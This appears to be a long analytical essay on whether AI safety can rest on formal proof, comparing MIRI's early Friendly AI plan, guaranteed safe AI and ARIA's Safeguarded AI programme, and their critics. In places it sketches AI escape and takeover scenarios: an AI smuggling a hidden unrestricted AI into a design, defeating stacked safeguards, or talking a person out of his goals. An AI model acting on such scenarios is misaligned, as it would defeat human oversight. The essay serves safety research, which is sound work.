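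Earlier in the meeting, Yudkowsky had said that neural networks were still around "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky had thought deep belief networks were something separate and better understood, but Steinhardt said they were neural networks under a new brand. The mistake did no damage because someone in the room worked in the field. A private team of mathematicians might not have had anyone to correct it.

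Adding reviewers inside the team may not solve this. Proofreaders can estimate how many errors remain in a text by having two people check it separately. If each finds 20 errors and 16 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. Together they have found 24, so about one should remain. But the method assumes that each error is as easy for one reader to spot as for the other, and that what one finds is independent of what the other finds. If both learned the subject from the same teacher and neither can see a certain kind of mistake, fifty such mistakes could remain and the estimate would still be one. Muehlhauser's plan was to train the members together and select them for commitment to the same cause, which makes shared blind spots more likely.

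Karnofsky concluded that the problem was too hard for "Eliezer and his like self-crafted team". He wanted a field like string theory, with many brilliant academics who did not depend on MIRI. Yudkowsky said he would like this idea much more if he could see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an ordinary general AI five years earlier. Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often after a government took control of it. He named no cases at the meeting and suggested looking for some.

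### Testing and layers of protection instead of proof

Engineers often have to show that a system is safe without proving it. One way is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The heater from earlier could have one. Its main claim might be that the heater never warms the bedroom above 30 degrees, and the evidence could be:

- the proof that the program switches the heater off above 25 degrees
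- calibration tests showing that the thermometer is accurate to within one degree
- records of 100,000 switching cycles in which the contacts never stuck
- a fuse that cuts the power at 28 degrees if any of the rest fails.

The proof is now one piece of evidence among several. Muehlhauser described a similar mix of methods at the 2013 meeting when he compared Friendly AI with sending a robot to Mars. Engineers test some parts statistically, prove certain properties of the software and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays cause a fault. He expected a superintelligence to need all of this and a lot more.

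Steinhardt thought the comparison with a Mars rover was a reason not to rely on proof for AI. Engineers can prove useful things about a rover partly because its surroundings are so restricted. "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff," he said. When Amodei asked whether people should respond to a more complicated system by trying harder for formal guarantees or by moving towards statistical ones, Steinhardt preferred the statistical approach. He also doubted that safety had to be built in from the start, because the more technical safety research people do, the later in development they can add the results.

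Yudkowsky accepted that if 1,000 independent draws from the same barrel produce no failures, the chance that the next one fails is less than one in a thousand. (Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, gives one in 1,002.) But he did not think this kind of statistical guarantee would cover a superintelligence, because it would not be another draw from the same barrel. Even if an AI behaved well in 10,000 simulations, it would then act in the real world with abilities it never had in the tests.

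He gave the example of an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. At first it can only do this by making people happy, so the programmers see it make people happy 10,000 times in a row and conclude that this is its goal. Then it becomes able to make smiling faces directly, and it covers everything with them, although its goal has not changed.

Steinhardt called this an "extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". He argued that the world changes constantly, so an AI that could not cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Amodei added that many potentially dangerous AIs might first make some basic mistake about the world and never become a threat. Yudkowsky replied that working is necessary but not sufficient for an AI to be safe, and that the AI in his example had made no mistake about the world. Experience will soon correct an AI that believes things fall upwards, but nothing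 in the world will show an AI that anything is wrong if a fault changes a tenth of its goals.

This is a strong reply to the idea that competence brings safety. It is a weaker argument for proof, because an AI proven to keep its goals through every rewrite would have kept the goal of producing smiles. The programmers needed to see what the goal was. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be easier than he expected, it would be because people found it easier to see inside an AI, and Amodei thought this was the centre of their disagreement.

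The two sides were closer on proof than they first seemed. Yudkowsky wanted proof only for the way the AI changes itself. The AI would reason about the outside world with probabilities, because he thought logic described that world badly. A safety case could include such a proof alongside tests of everything else. But he would not have accepted one based on tests alone, because he did not believe testing could establish even a 90 per cent chance that a superintelligence would behave well.

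Several safeguards may work where one would fail. In the discussion of Fox and Sotala's post, a commenter argued that an AI is less likely to get past two safeguards than past either one alone. If each fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. Someone objected that a superhuman AI would find a single weakness that defeated both, in which case the chance would stay at one in ten. The first commenter said this was "ascribing magical powers" to the AI. For any real pair of safeguards, the chance that both fail is probably between these two figures, and estimating it requires knowing how the safeguards work.

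One safeguard can also stop another from working. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI for a way to cure malaria and getting back a design with a small, unrestricted AI hidden inside it under a harmless name. Amodei said that people could catch this by having the AI predict what would happen with and without the extra component. Yudkowsky agreed that this would work unless someone had earlier forbidden the AI to predict more than a year ahead because that seemed safer.

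Another proposal was for the AI to leave the Earth alone, so that a mistake in its goals could do only limited harm. A commenter could not see how to make this work, because an AI that was indifferent to the Earth would destroy it as a side effect. If the AI instead blocked all contact between the Earth and the rest of the universe, it would trap people here permanently, even if the rest of the design turned out well.

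Barak is more hopeful about layers, and he does not think any single brilliant idea will replace them. He expects AI safety to resemble computer security, where much of the protection comes from routine work done in advance. Finding a flaw in a program helps little without a secure way to send out a repair, and people adopt repairs slowly. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a widely used method for checking that data has not changed, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. Barak also doubts that a safety method will work on future AIs if it shows no sign of working on current ones, which counts heavily against a team that plans to finish its theory before building anything.

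He puts detection ahead of prevention because an attacker needs to get past an AI's refusal of dangerous requests only once, but has to escape monitoring every time. If each request has a 5 per cent chance of being detected, someone who makes 50 requests has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent, chance of getting caught. The same compounding worried Yudkowsky, but here it helps the defenders. Monitoring on this scale takes a large organisation with staff to investigate what it finds, which a team of ten mathematicians could not provide.

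Commercial aviation shows how safe a technology can become without a proof of the whole system. Barak puts its rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. But it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of about a hundred, halving them every seven or eight years. He does not think AI developers have 50 years. They also have no single measure of success like a safe landing, because a general AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can use intelligence.

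Airlines could learn from crashes because no crash ended aviation. Barak thinks AI can be similar, because the harm a badly behaved AI can do depends on how powerful it is compared with everything around it. He compares such an AI to North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons but is now poor and isolated. He thinks people can survive a bad AI and learn from it as long as most of the powerful AIs are working for the defenders. He accepts that "we'd be doomed" if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, which is the situation the small team was preparing for.

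## The case for proofs built by a wider programme

Dalrymple and colleagues share the institute's doubts about testing, but they treat safety guarantees as a research programme for a whole field. The 17 authors come from universities, companies and a government agency. In their programme, AI systems would do most of the proving, and people would decide what counts as safe and write it down in a form open to outside challenge.

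Yudkowsky wanted an AI whose rewrites of its own code were provably correct, so that people could trust it from then on. Under guaranteed safe AI, a plan runs only if it comes with a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that makes the plans.

### A plan that runs only with a proof

An electricity grid controller shows how the world model, the specification and the verifier fit together. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) lists grid balancing as a possible early demonstration.

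The world model takes the current state of the grid and a plan, and returns what could happen if the plan ran. Suppose forecasters expect customers to use 500 megawatts over the next five minutes. The model might allow for demand up to 20 megawatts higher or lower, and for the failure of any one generator. It doesn't have to predict which of these will happen.

The safety specification classifies each possible future as acceptable or unacceptable. For the power grid, it might require the generators and batteries together to meet demand at every moment.

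The verifier takes in the plan, the world model and the specification, and returns either a proof that every future the model allows is acceptable or a report that it has no proof. Some verifiers also return a counterexample, a future in which the plan fails.

Say the AI proposes to run the generators at 500 megawatts in total, with none above 80, and to keep 90 megawatts of battery power ready. The verifier rejects this plan. If demand reaches 520 and a generator producing 80 fails, the other generators supply 420 and the grid is 100 megawatts short. The AI tries again with 100 megawatts of battery power. The shortage can never exceed

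520 − (500 − 80) = 100,

so this plan has a proof, and it runs.

The argument holds whatever the AI's reason for proposing the plan. The AI may be badly trained, or may even be trying to cause a blackout, but a plan that risks a blackout has no proof. The AI can also find the proof. Finding one means searching an enormous number of candidates (an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100), while checking one only means reading it step by step. Dalrymple and colleagues say the checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can write and inspect it themselves.

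But a grid has to keep running while an AI looks for a proof. Dalrymple's solution is a backup controller that only returns the system to a safe state. Before each plan runs, the verifier must also show that the backup could very probably still take over afterwards. If the next proof fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous proof covers that case. A plan that saved fuel by draining the batteries would fail this test, even if nobody lost power during the plan's five minutes.

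All of this assumes that the world model is right. If demand jumps to 540 megawatts, which the model treats as impossible, a monitor can detect the change and switch to the backup. But no monitor will catch a kind of harm that nobody thought to measure. This is a common objection to writing specifications for anything much less contained than a grid.

Most real specifications would limit a probability, since no grid can survive every conceivable set of failures. In one of Dalrymple's examples, there must be less than a one in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. An AI that makes a plan every five minutes makes 105,120 a year, so applying that limit to each plan separately would allow about ten harmful plans a year. Keeping the risk for the whole year below one in 10,000 requires a limit of about one in a billion on each plan.

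"Done nothing" also needs a careful definition. A grid that receives no instructions would probably black out, so an AI that caused a blackout could still satisfy the rule. For a grid, the baseline should be how people run it now.

### Who writes the assumptions

Ten mathematicians would not know enough about power lines, hospitals and epidemics to write world models for all of them. Dalrymple wanted a tool that would let experts who are not mathematicians build models that fit together. For example, a model of an epidemic might include a lockdown, which changes how much electricity people use at home, and the grid model would have to account for that.

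Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the proof holds in every possible world and needs no model. Engineers have written good models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated surroundings, an AI could draft the model from scientific papers and data, and experts could check it. People are especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things people might do in the model and making the proof cover all of them. This makes the proof safer but harder to find, because the AI must allow for things people almost never do.

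Dalrymple would have people review every change to the models and specifications. He would also limit the AI systems that help write them to roughly human-level intelligence, while the AI that acts could be far more intelligent. This is sensible because an AI that could insert a false assumption into the world model unnoticed would not need to exploit a flaw in the proof checker.

The paper's political argument for openness is a better answer to the problem of supervision than anything in the small team's plan. Ideally the public would help decide which risks are acceptable, and regulators could challenge each assumption. Rival governments could check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify partly because each could verify the others' actions.

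Proponents also expect that once developers have a good specification and the tools to verify it, checking each new system will take much less work, whereas a thorough set of tests has to be repeated for every new AI. That is plausible for a hundred similar grids, but less so for a general AI that people keep using in new ways, since each new use may need its own world model.

### Proofs in chips and laboratories

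A guarantee for one grid controller does not stop someone else from running an AI with no guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, therefore want proofs built into the hardware, software and infrastructure that any dangerous AI would have to use. Both later co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, which includes their proposal in the family of approaches it describes.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts with *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They would build chips that run only programs that pass this check. A "provable contract" would apply the same kind of check to physical actions, so a drone, for instance, could not take off without a proof that the flight was safe. Other contracts would control how people could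 change the rules, perhaps by requiring a vote.

They apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was harmless, the laboratory's DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones would not fly. The group would have to get past every check. However, the design software and the synthesiser would probably use the same definition of a dangerous virus, so a mistake in that definition could let the group past both.

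Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will mostly not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. A network could discover a useful method, and other AI tools could then turn it into ordinary code with a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues allow any kind of AI, including neural networks, as long as the verifier can approve the system or its output.

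The two physicists would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains. They compare a developer to a drug company, which must show that a drug meets agreed standards before selling it. The developer would have to do the same for an AI, but the chips themselves would enforce the decision.

Their title calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or general AI). They argue that if a system has no proof of safety, a hostile AI will very likely find a weakness in it. If so, people need proofs, but they may be unable to get them. The full plan also requires nearly everyone to take part. Chips already in use would run unproved code, and a single large manufacturer that refused to join could keep selling such chips.

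Parts of the plan are useful even without universal agreement. A computer that provably rejects anyone without valid credentials protects its owner whatever other people do. A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens removes one way of getting them, although someone determined could look for another machine.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest attempt described here to develop these ideas. The budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027.

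Dalrymple, its first director, set out to test three sceptical claims. He planned a modelling language and proof checker to answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Machine-learning research would address the claim that an AI with a safety proof would perform too poorly to compete, and real applications would address the claim that businesses would ignore such an AI even if it performed well.

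The work went to many small groups. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, two of them led by independent researchers. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* notice had given 10 to 16 as the expected number of awards, worth up to £3.5 million in total for the first year. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for the software and the tools for working with it. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, offered another £3.4 million for research on social and political questions, such as how the public should take part in decisions. ARIA funded six teams to do this research.

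Nine more teams worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Much of this work comes before any proof. The start-up HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply business and built mathematical models of the supply chains.

Dalrymple wanted the theory and tools to be public, but not the machine learning research, because a recipe for building AI that reliably satisfies any specification would also help people with harmful specifications. He planned to put that research in a single secure institution with strict rules about what it could publish. This plan was close to the compromise someone had suggested to the institute years earlier.

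ARIA set aside £18 million for that institution and then cancelled the plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple attributed the decision to rapid progress at the leading AI companies. ARIA decided that building tools for the next generation of AI would be more useful than training specialised AI systems to use its tools.

Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. In a new version of *Safeguarded AI* published in May 2026, Ammann says the £18 million went to the tools. ARIA also dropped the next round of applications in physical systems, such as energy networks, and moved the main effort to cybersecurity. The existing projects could finish, and grid balancing remains a longer-term aim.

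The change also means that the programme no longer does much to address the race between AI developers that worried the institute's critics. Dalrymple had hoped to make a slower, safer route attractive to competing developers. In his simple game-theory model, they could agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees, and none would gain by breaking the agreement, provided the guaranteed systems made the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and meanwhile earned more than 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI could. By 2026 Ammann thought a timely international agreement had become less likely, and the programme now has the worthwhile aim of making society more resilient.

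Cybersecurity is a reasonable place to start because a program's behaviour is easier to describe than a city's. In a May 2026 call for proposals, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA offered £20 million for three to six teams of builders, typically with two to four people each, and one team of attackers. It planned to give the builders six weeks to write and verify a piece of software, and the attackers a week to break it. Another week would be for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA eventually awarded £22 million to eight projects.

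Attackers look for whatever a specification leaves out. ARIA's case for proof excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, compromise suppliers or read secrets from physical signals. ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. Success would therefore be valuable, but we would learn mostly about code rather than the world outside the computer.

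Small teams still have a role in the wider programme. Ammann hopes that a few people will be able to direct and check a much larger group of AI agents. The agents would do the proofs while the people concentrated on the specifications and assumptions. A group of four could then do verification work that once needed a large laboratory, although it would still depend on other people's AI systems, tools and knowledge.

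### What divides the three positions

The small team, its critics and the supporters of a wider programme give different answers to five questions.

1. **What can people specify?** The institute needed a definition of good goals and a way to prove that an AI would keep them. The wider programme needs a description of each place where an AI will act, so it can start with grids or software and leave "good" for later. If only such narrow cases have usable specifications, the programme may produce many safe controllers but no safe general AI.

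2. **Does trust survive self-modification?** The institute's plan fails if it does not. A gate partly avoids the problem, because the AI behind it can change freely while the world model, specification and checker stay the same. Once AI systems start improving those too, people again need a reason to trust the new version. Ammann lists as an open question whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

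3. **How much labour do proofs take?** Hand-written proofs would limit ten people to a small program. The wider programme expects AI to remove most of that limit, and AI systems can already write short programs with proofs. Cheap proofs would help a small team, but they would not necessarily help it catch up, since its larger rivals could use the same tools.

4. **Can proofs cover trained networks?** The institute hoped to design its AI from theory, while today's leading systems are neural networks that nobody designed in that sense. Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the networks with ordinary code. Ammann says that a direct proof that a network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and she prefers to train a second network to find a mathematical certificate that a simpler program can check.

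5. **What does a general AI cost to build?** ARIA can leave this to the AI companies, because its £59 million pays for tools and applications. A small team that wants to build its own AI cannot. If general AI turns out to be cheap, ten people might build one, but so might many careless groups. If it is very expensive, the most a small team can contribute is a proof, a tool or an idea, and someone else has to choose to use it.

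## What a safety proof would have to say about the world

Nobody can prove that an AI is safe without first defining "safe". The Friendly AI plan needed a formal statement of what people value. Guaranteed safe AI needs only a limit on the chance of particular harms, which is easier to write. But a proof that an AI stays within that limit is only as reliable as the description of the world it uses.

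### Human values as a formula

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that programmers give the AI a procedure for finding values, which he called *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes agree. He preferred this to giving the AI a list of good things to pursue, because the programmers would leave something out and the AI might then pursue the incomplete list forever.

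But the procedure is still in English. "Knew more", for example, leaves open the order in which a person learns things. Someone who hears the case against eating meat before the case for it may reach a different view from someone who hears the case for it first. A formula has to fix the order or specify what the AI should do when the order matters. Dai's example, "thought longer", has the same problem. The formula also has to separate a person's wishes from habits, mistakes and passing moods.

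Even a perfect account of each person's wishes would leave the problem of combining them. Suppose three people rank three futures:

- Ann prefers A to B and B to C.
- Ben prefers B to C and C to A.
- Cat prefers C to A and A to B.

Suppose three people are choosing between A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority rule produces a cycle in which every option loses to another. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is supposed to act only where people's wishes agree, but someone has to decide how much agreement is enough. Requiring unanimity would let one person block almost anything, while a two-thirds rule would produce the same cycle, because two of the three people hold each of these preferences.

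So far, CEV only describes the formula people would like to have, so nobody can prove that an AI follows it. This doesn't show that such a formula is impossible.

One forum participant doubted that a safe AI needed any of this, and compared two requests. The first asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, without escaping from its computer. The second asks it to carry out humanity's CEV. The participant thought the first was obviously easier to formalise, although someone else guessed that the two were about equally hard. The better objection was that an AI that stays in its computer does nothing to stop another group from building one that escapes. The institute wanted an AI that people could trust to shape the future on its own, and a rule against escaping would not make an AI trustworthy in that way.

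### A limit on a listed harm

The narrower kind of specification has the form

P_M(H before T) ≤ ε.

A safety proof would have to show that, under a world model M, the probability of a harm H from an agreed list occurring within a time limit T is at most a small number ε. For example, it might show that the chance of a blackout this year is no more than one in a million under the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a rule against harming people needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and that neither is easy to define in general. People can sometimes define harm for one setting, or use several specifications in case one is inadequate. The definition of guaranteed safe AI also requires the model of the world to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which is difficult outside a setting like a laboratory or a power grid.

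The proof is about P_M, the probability in the model. Suppose that for any event, the model's probability and the real one differ by at most δ. Then the real chance of the harm is at most

P_M(H before T) + δ ≤ ε + δ.

If the proof bounds the chance of failure at one in a million (ε) and the model error is 1 per cent (δ), the overall bound is 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1 per cent. A proof a thousand times stronger would barely change this. Once δ is much larger than ε, only a better model can lower the bound much.

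Model errors compound over many steps, so δ grows with time. If a grid controller makes a new plan every five minutes, the chance of a model error at each step must be below about one in a hundred billion to keep δ below one in a million for a year. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, suggests proving safety for only a short period at a time, with a safe mode to fall back on. This makes each proof easier to find, but the errors still add up just as quickly over a year of use.

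People can estimate δ only by comparing the model with the world, which brings back the testing that proof was meant to improve on. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which people can conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of passing that test, and the test would have to run for three million miles to bring the chance down to 5 per cent. The result also might not last, because human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Well-tested physics can supply some parts of a model with far less error, but not the parts about other drivers.

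Another way to deal with model error is to make the model vaguer, as when the grid model allowed for a range of demand. A model that allows everything the real world can do is called a *sound overapproximation*. A proof that covers every future in such a model also covers the real one, so δ is no longer needed.

The model may allow so much that no plan can be proved safe. In a small example from Omohundro, a program knows only that *x* lies between 0 and 1, and has to bound *x* − *x*. If it treats the two *x*'s separately, it concludes that the answer lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, even though the answer is always 0. Cutting the range into ten pieces narrows the bound to between −0.1 and 0.1, and a method that treats the two *x*'s as the same number gives exactly 0. There may be no similar way to narrow the outcomes in a model of a city. If the model allows people to do anything at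 all, it allows a disaster whatever the AI does.

One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". That is too harsh for models of heaters and power grids, where engineers already work with worst cases, but reasonable for models that would have to bound what a whole population might do.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

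The same defence identifies two substantial critiques, a talk by the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson took supporters to be promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe called this unfair, because the specification can itself be a limit on a probability. Dickson replied that for the worst threats only a limit very close to zero would be interesting, since a DNA synthesiser that makes a bioweapon 1 per cent of the time would be too dangerous to use. Both have a point, since Dalrymple and colleagues allow for probabilities but Tegmark and Omohundro promise a guarantee.

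Proofs are about symbols, and Dickson's main example of this limit is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out design errors in part of the lander's computer system, but the result did not cover the landing. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40.

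Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter, which holds up to energies of about 10¹¹ electron volts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than ten. Nor does a proof have to simulate every particle. For a weight of mass *m* on a frictionless spring of stiffness *k*, the total energy

E = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

never changes, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/*k*) from its resting point, however long it swings. Other commenters doubted that anything as complicated as a brain-sized neural network would have such a convenient law. One added that a person who knew only the fundamental theory, and had never seen ice, could not work out how water freezes under pressure. In practice engineers use approximations chosen for each problem, and every approximation adds something to δ.

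Omohundro also pointed to the millions of bridges that stand because engineers follow good rules. An AI could design a bridge and prove that the design follows them. A critic answered that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stay up. An AI that wanted it to collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would not protect against such an AI, and his own best example is Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. By repeatedly reading certain memory cells, an attacker can flip bits in neighbouring cells, which should be impossible according to the digital description of the chip.

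This matters a lot for δ, because an attacker looks for the event where the model is most wrong, and ordinary use only shows how wrong it is on common events.

Choosing how much detail to model is a problem even without an attacker. After a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in 2024, Omohundro asked whether provable engineering could prevent such accidents. A commenter replied that proving the ship keeps its power is trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, and impossible at the level of basic physics. A proof at any level in between depends on someone's list of what can go wrong.

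**The worst threats are too complicated to model.** Dickson argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a person has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

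Omohundro answered that the synthesiser doesn't need to know what is harmful. It could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a safety committee or a government database, and a proof could show that nobody can bypass this check. This is probably the most practical idea in the exchange, but the proof would then show that the machine makes only signed sequences, not that those sequences are harmless. The committee would still have to use ordinary science to judge which ones to approve.

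**Nobody can measure the starting conditions.** Google researchers and their colleagues spent years mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1,400 terabytes, and at that rate a whole brain would need more than a billion. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that predicting an exact outcome requires exact starting conditions, but proving that the outcome stays within limits often doesn't. The heater proof supports this, since it assumed only that the room started below 25 degrees and didn't need the position of every air molecule. Dickson's objection still holds where small unknown details decide the outcome, as they can when a drug is toxic only to some people.

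Dickson's weakest objection is that AI will help too late. He accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs, but doubted that it would soon help much with models and specifications, where he thought the real difficulty lay. He argued that an AI at the level of a human expert would only add to the millions of hours experts have already spent on these problems. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reports that AI systems given a specification could write a program with a proof 82 per cent of the time in the language Dafny and 27 per cent in Lean, but Dickson had already granted that AI would improve at this part. His objection is weak because he allowed for several orders of magnitude more expert labour and then said it may not be disruptive, which is hard to believe of any field of science.

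**The machine in use may not match the one in the proof.** A buyer can check a proof about a synthesiser's design but can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench matches that design down to the last transistor. The user of a chatbot running on someone else's computer can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concluded that such proofs would need constant physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Omohundro would use hardware that erases its own secret keys when it detects tampering, along with trustworthy records of where each component came from. These measures would help after the hardware leaves the factory, but someone would still have to inspect the factory. Rival governments' trust in a shared proof would therefore depend on letting each other's inspectors in.

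Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, sums up the general complaint as "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather people listed the threats and asked why each would or wouldn't be a problem. The best reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets other people see and challenge them. Moving the problem into a written model can be progress if it lets more people work on it.

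### A bet on an unpickable lock

Both sides wanted a test case small enough to settle. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists projects that could show the approach working, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Omohundro explained in the comments that lock-pickers succeed because the part of the lock that senses the key also checks it, so probing that part reveals information. He suggested that a better lock would use separate parts for sensing and checking.

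Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper, called the lock a "beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet that nobody would manage it. Omohundro said he was not into betting, but one of the paper's co-authors accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000.

Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design, if the verification does not show that mechanical picking is impossible, or if fewer than three locks matching it exist. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys. If the locks do exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an expert succeeds, and the other side wins if credible attempts fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half the stake to charity. A member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong agreed to settle disputes, probably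 by a team vote.

At those stakes the co-author breaks even with about a 9 per cent chance of winning. The co-author had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months. After seeing none, the co-author put the chance of winning below 10 per cent but did not concede. The first deadline has not yet passed.

If nobody builds the lock, such a proof may still be possible, but nobody will have thought it worth the trouble in more than two years. That would be discouraging for proofs about hospitals, which are far more complex than a palm-sized object with a few moving parts. Even the lock needs a careful specification. Commenters asked whether picking would include using an electronic key that changes shape as it probes the lock, or a robot arm that takes the real key out of its owner's pocket.

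### What Rice's theorem rules out

Another objection is purely mathematical. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, rules out any general method for deciding whether a program behaves in a given way, such as never opening the valve. The theorem applies to any behavior that some programs have and others lack.

The proof is short. Suppose someone had a checker that could examine any program and always say correctly whether it ever opens the valve. Take any program P, and write a new program Q that does two things:

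1. It runs P with no access to the valve.
2. If P finishes, it opens the valve.

Q opens the valve if and only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that for every program. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the result. It would run for ever if the result was "finishes" and stop if the result was "runs for ever".

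The theorem applies to a checker that must give the right answer for every program. A safety checker can instead approve only programs that come with a valid proof and reject everything else, including some safe programs. When people raised Turing's result, Omohundro replied that engineers don't have to verify software in general, because they can design their own software to be verifiable. For example, a loop that counts down from ten, subtracting one on each pass and ending at zero, must stop because the counter reaches zero after ten passes. A programmer who writes the loop that way can prove it stops with little extra work.

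Omohundro went too far when he added that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every safety property a system has must have a formal proof. The theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that are true in every mathematical structure that fits the axioms, and a statement can be true of a real program without meeting that condition. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and opens a valve if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the valve never opens, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem those axioms cannot prove that it never will. A designer can avoid writing such a program, but Löb's theorem makes a related problem harder to avoid for an AI that rewrites itself.

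### Whether security already requires an account of goals

One way to avoid the difficulty of formalising human values is to leave them out and prove only that computers are secure. Nick Szabo, who had worked on digital money, thought computer security was the only useful thing to ask about. If there is no shortcut for breaking a cipher, it protects a message however clever the attacker is and whatever the attacker wants, because the attacker can only guess the key. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

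Dai had once believed something similar. He started Crypto++, a widely used cryptography library, partly to improve defences against future superhuman intelligences. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that attackers seemed to have the advantage in every kind of security except cryptography. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which were written to provide security, had contained flaws that let attackers in.

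His other, more fundamental reason is that full security includes protecting a person's goals. Suppose a man lives in an impregnable fortress, and an AI sends him a philosophical argument that is wrong but completely convinces him. He gives up his own goals and adopts the AI's, though no one has breached his walls and he still owns everything he owned before. Or suppose the AI does this to his robot servant, which goes on believing that it serves him. To say that the man or the robot is no longer secure, we have to specify what their goals were and what counts as a legitimate change to them. Dai therefore concluded that solving security in full generality is essentially the same problem as Friendly AI.

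Szabo replied that "goals" meant little unless they were defined for actual algorithms or clearly defined classes of algorithms. He suggested studying *postconditions*, statements that must be true when a program finishes, and having other software ignore any program that violates its postconditions. He also thought law was a better guide than a newly invented philosophy, because millions of people have tested law on one another for centuries. Another commenter pointed out that the law restrains the weak more easily than the strong, and that banks regularly outmanoeuvre their regulators.

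Postconditions are enough for a cipher or a lock, because we can define a breach in advance. They don't help with the fortress, because nobody knows how to write "he has not been misled" as a condition. Dai's argument therefore counts against a general guarantee, but not against the narrow ones.

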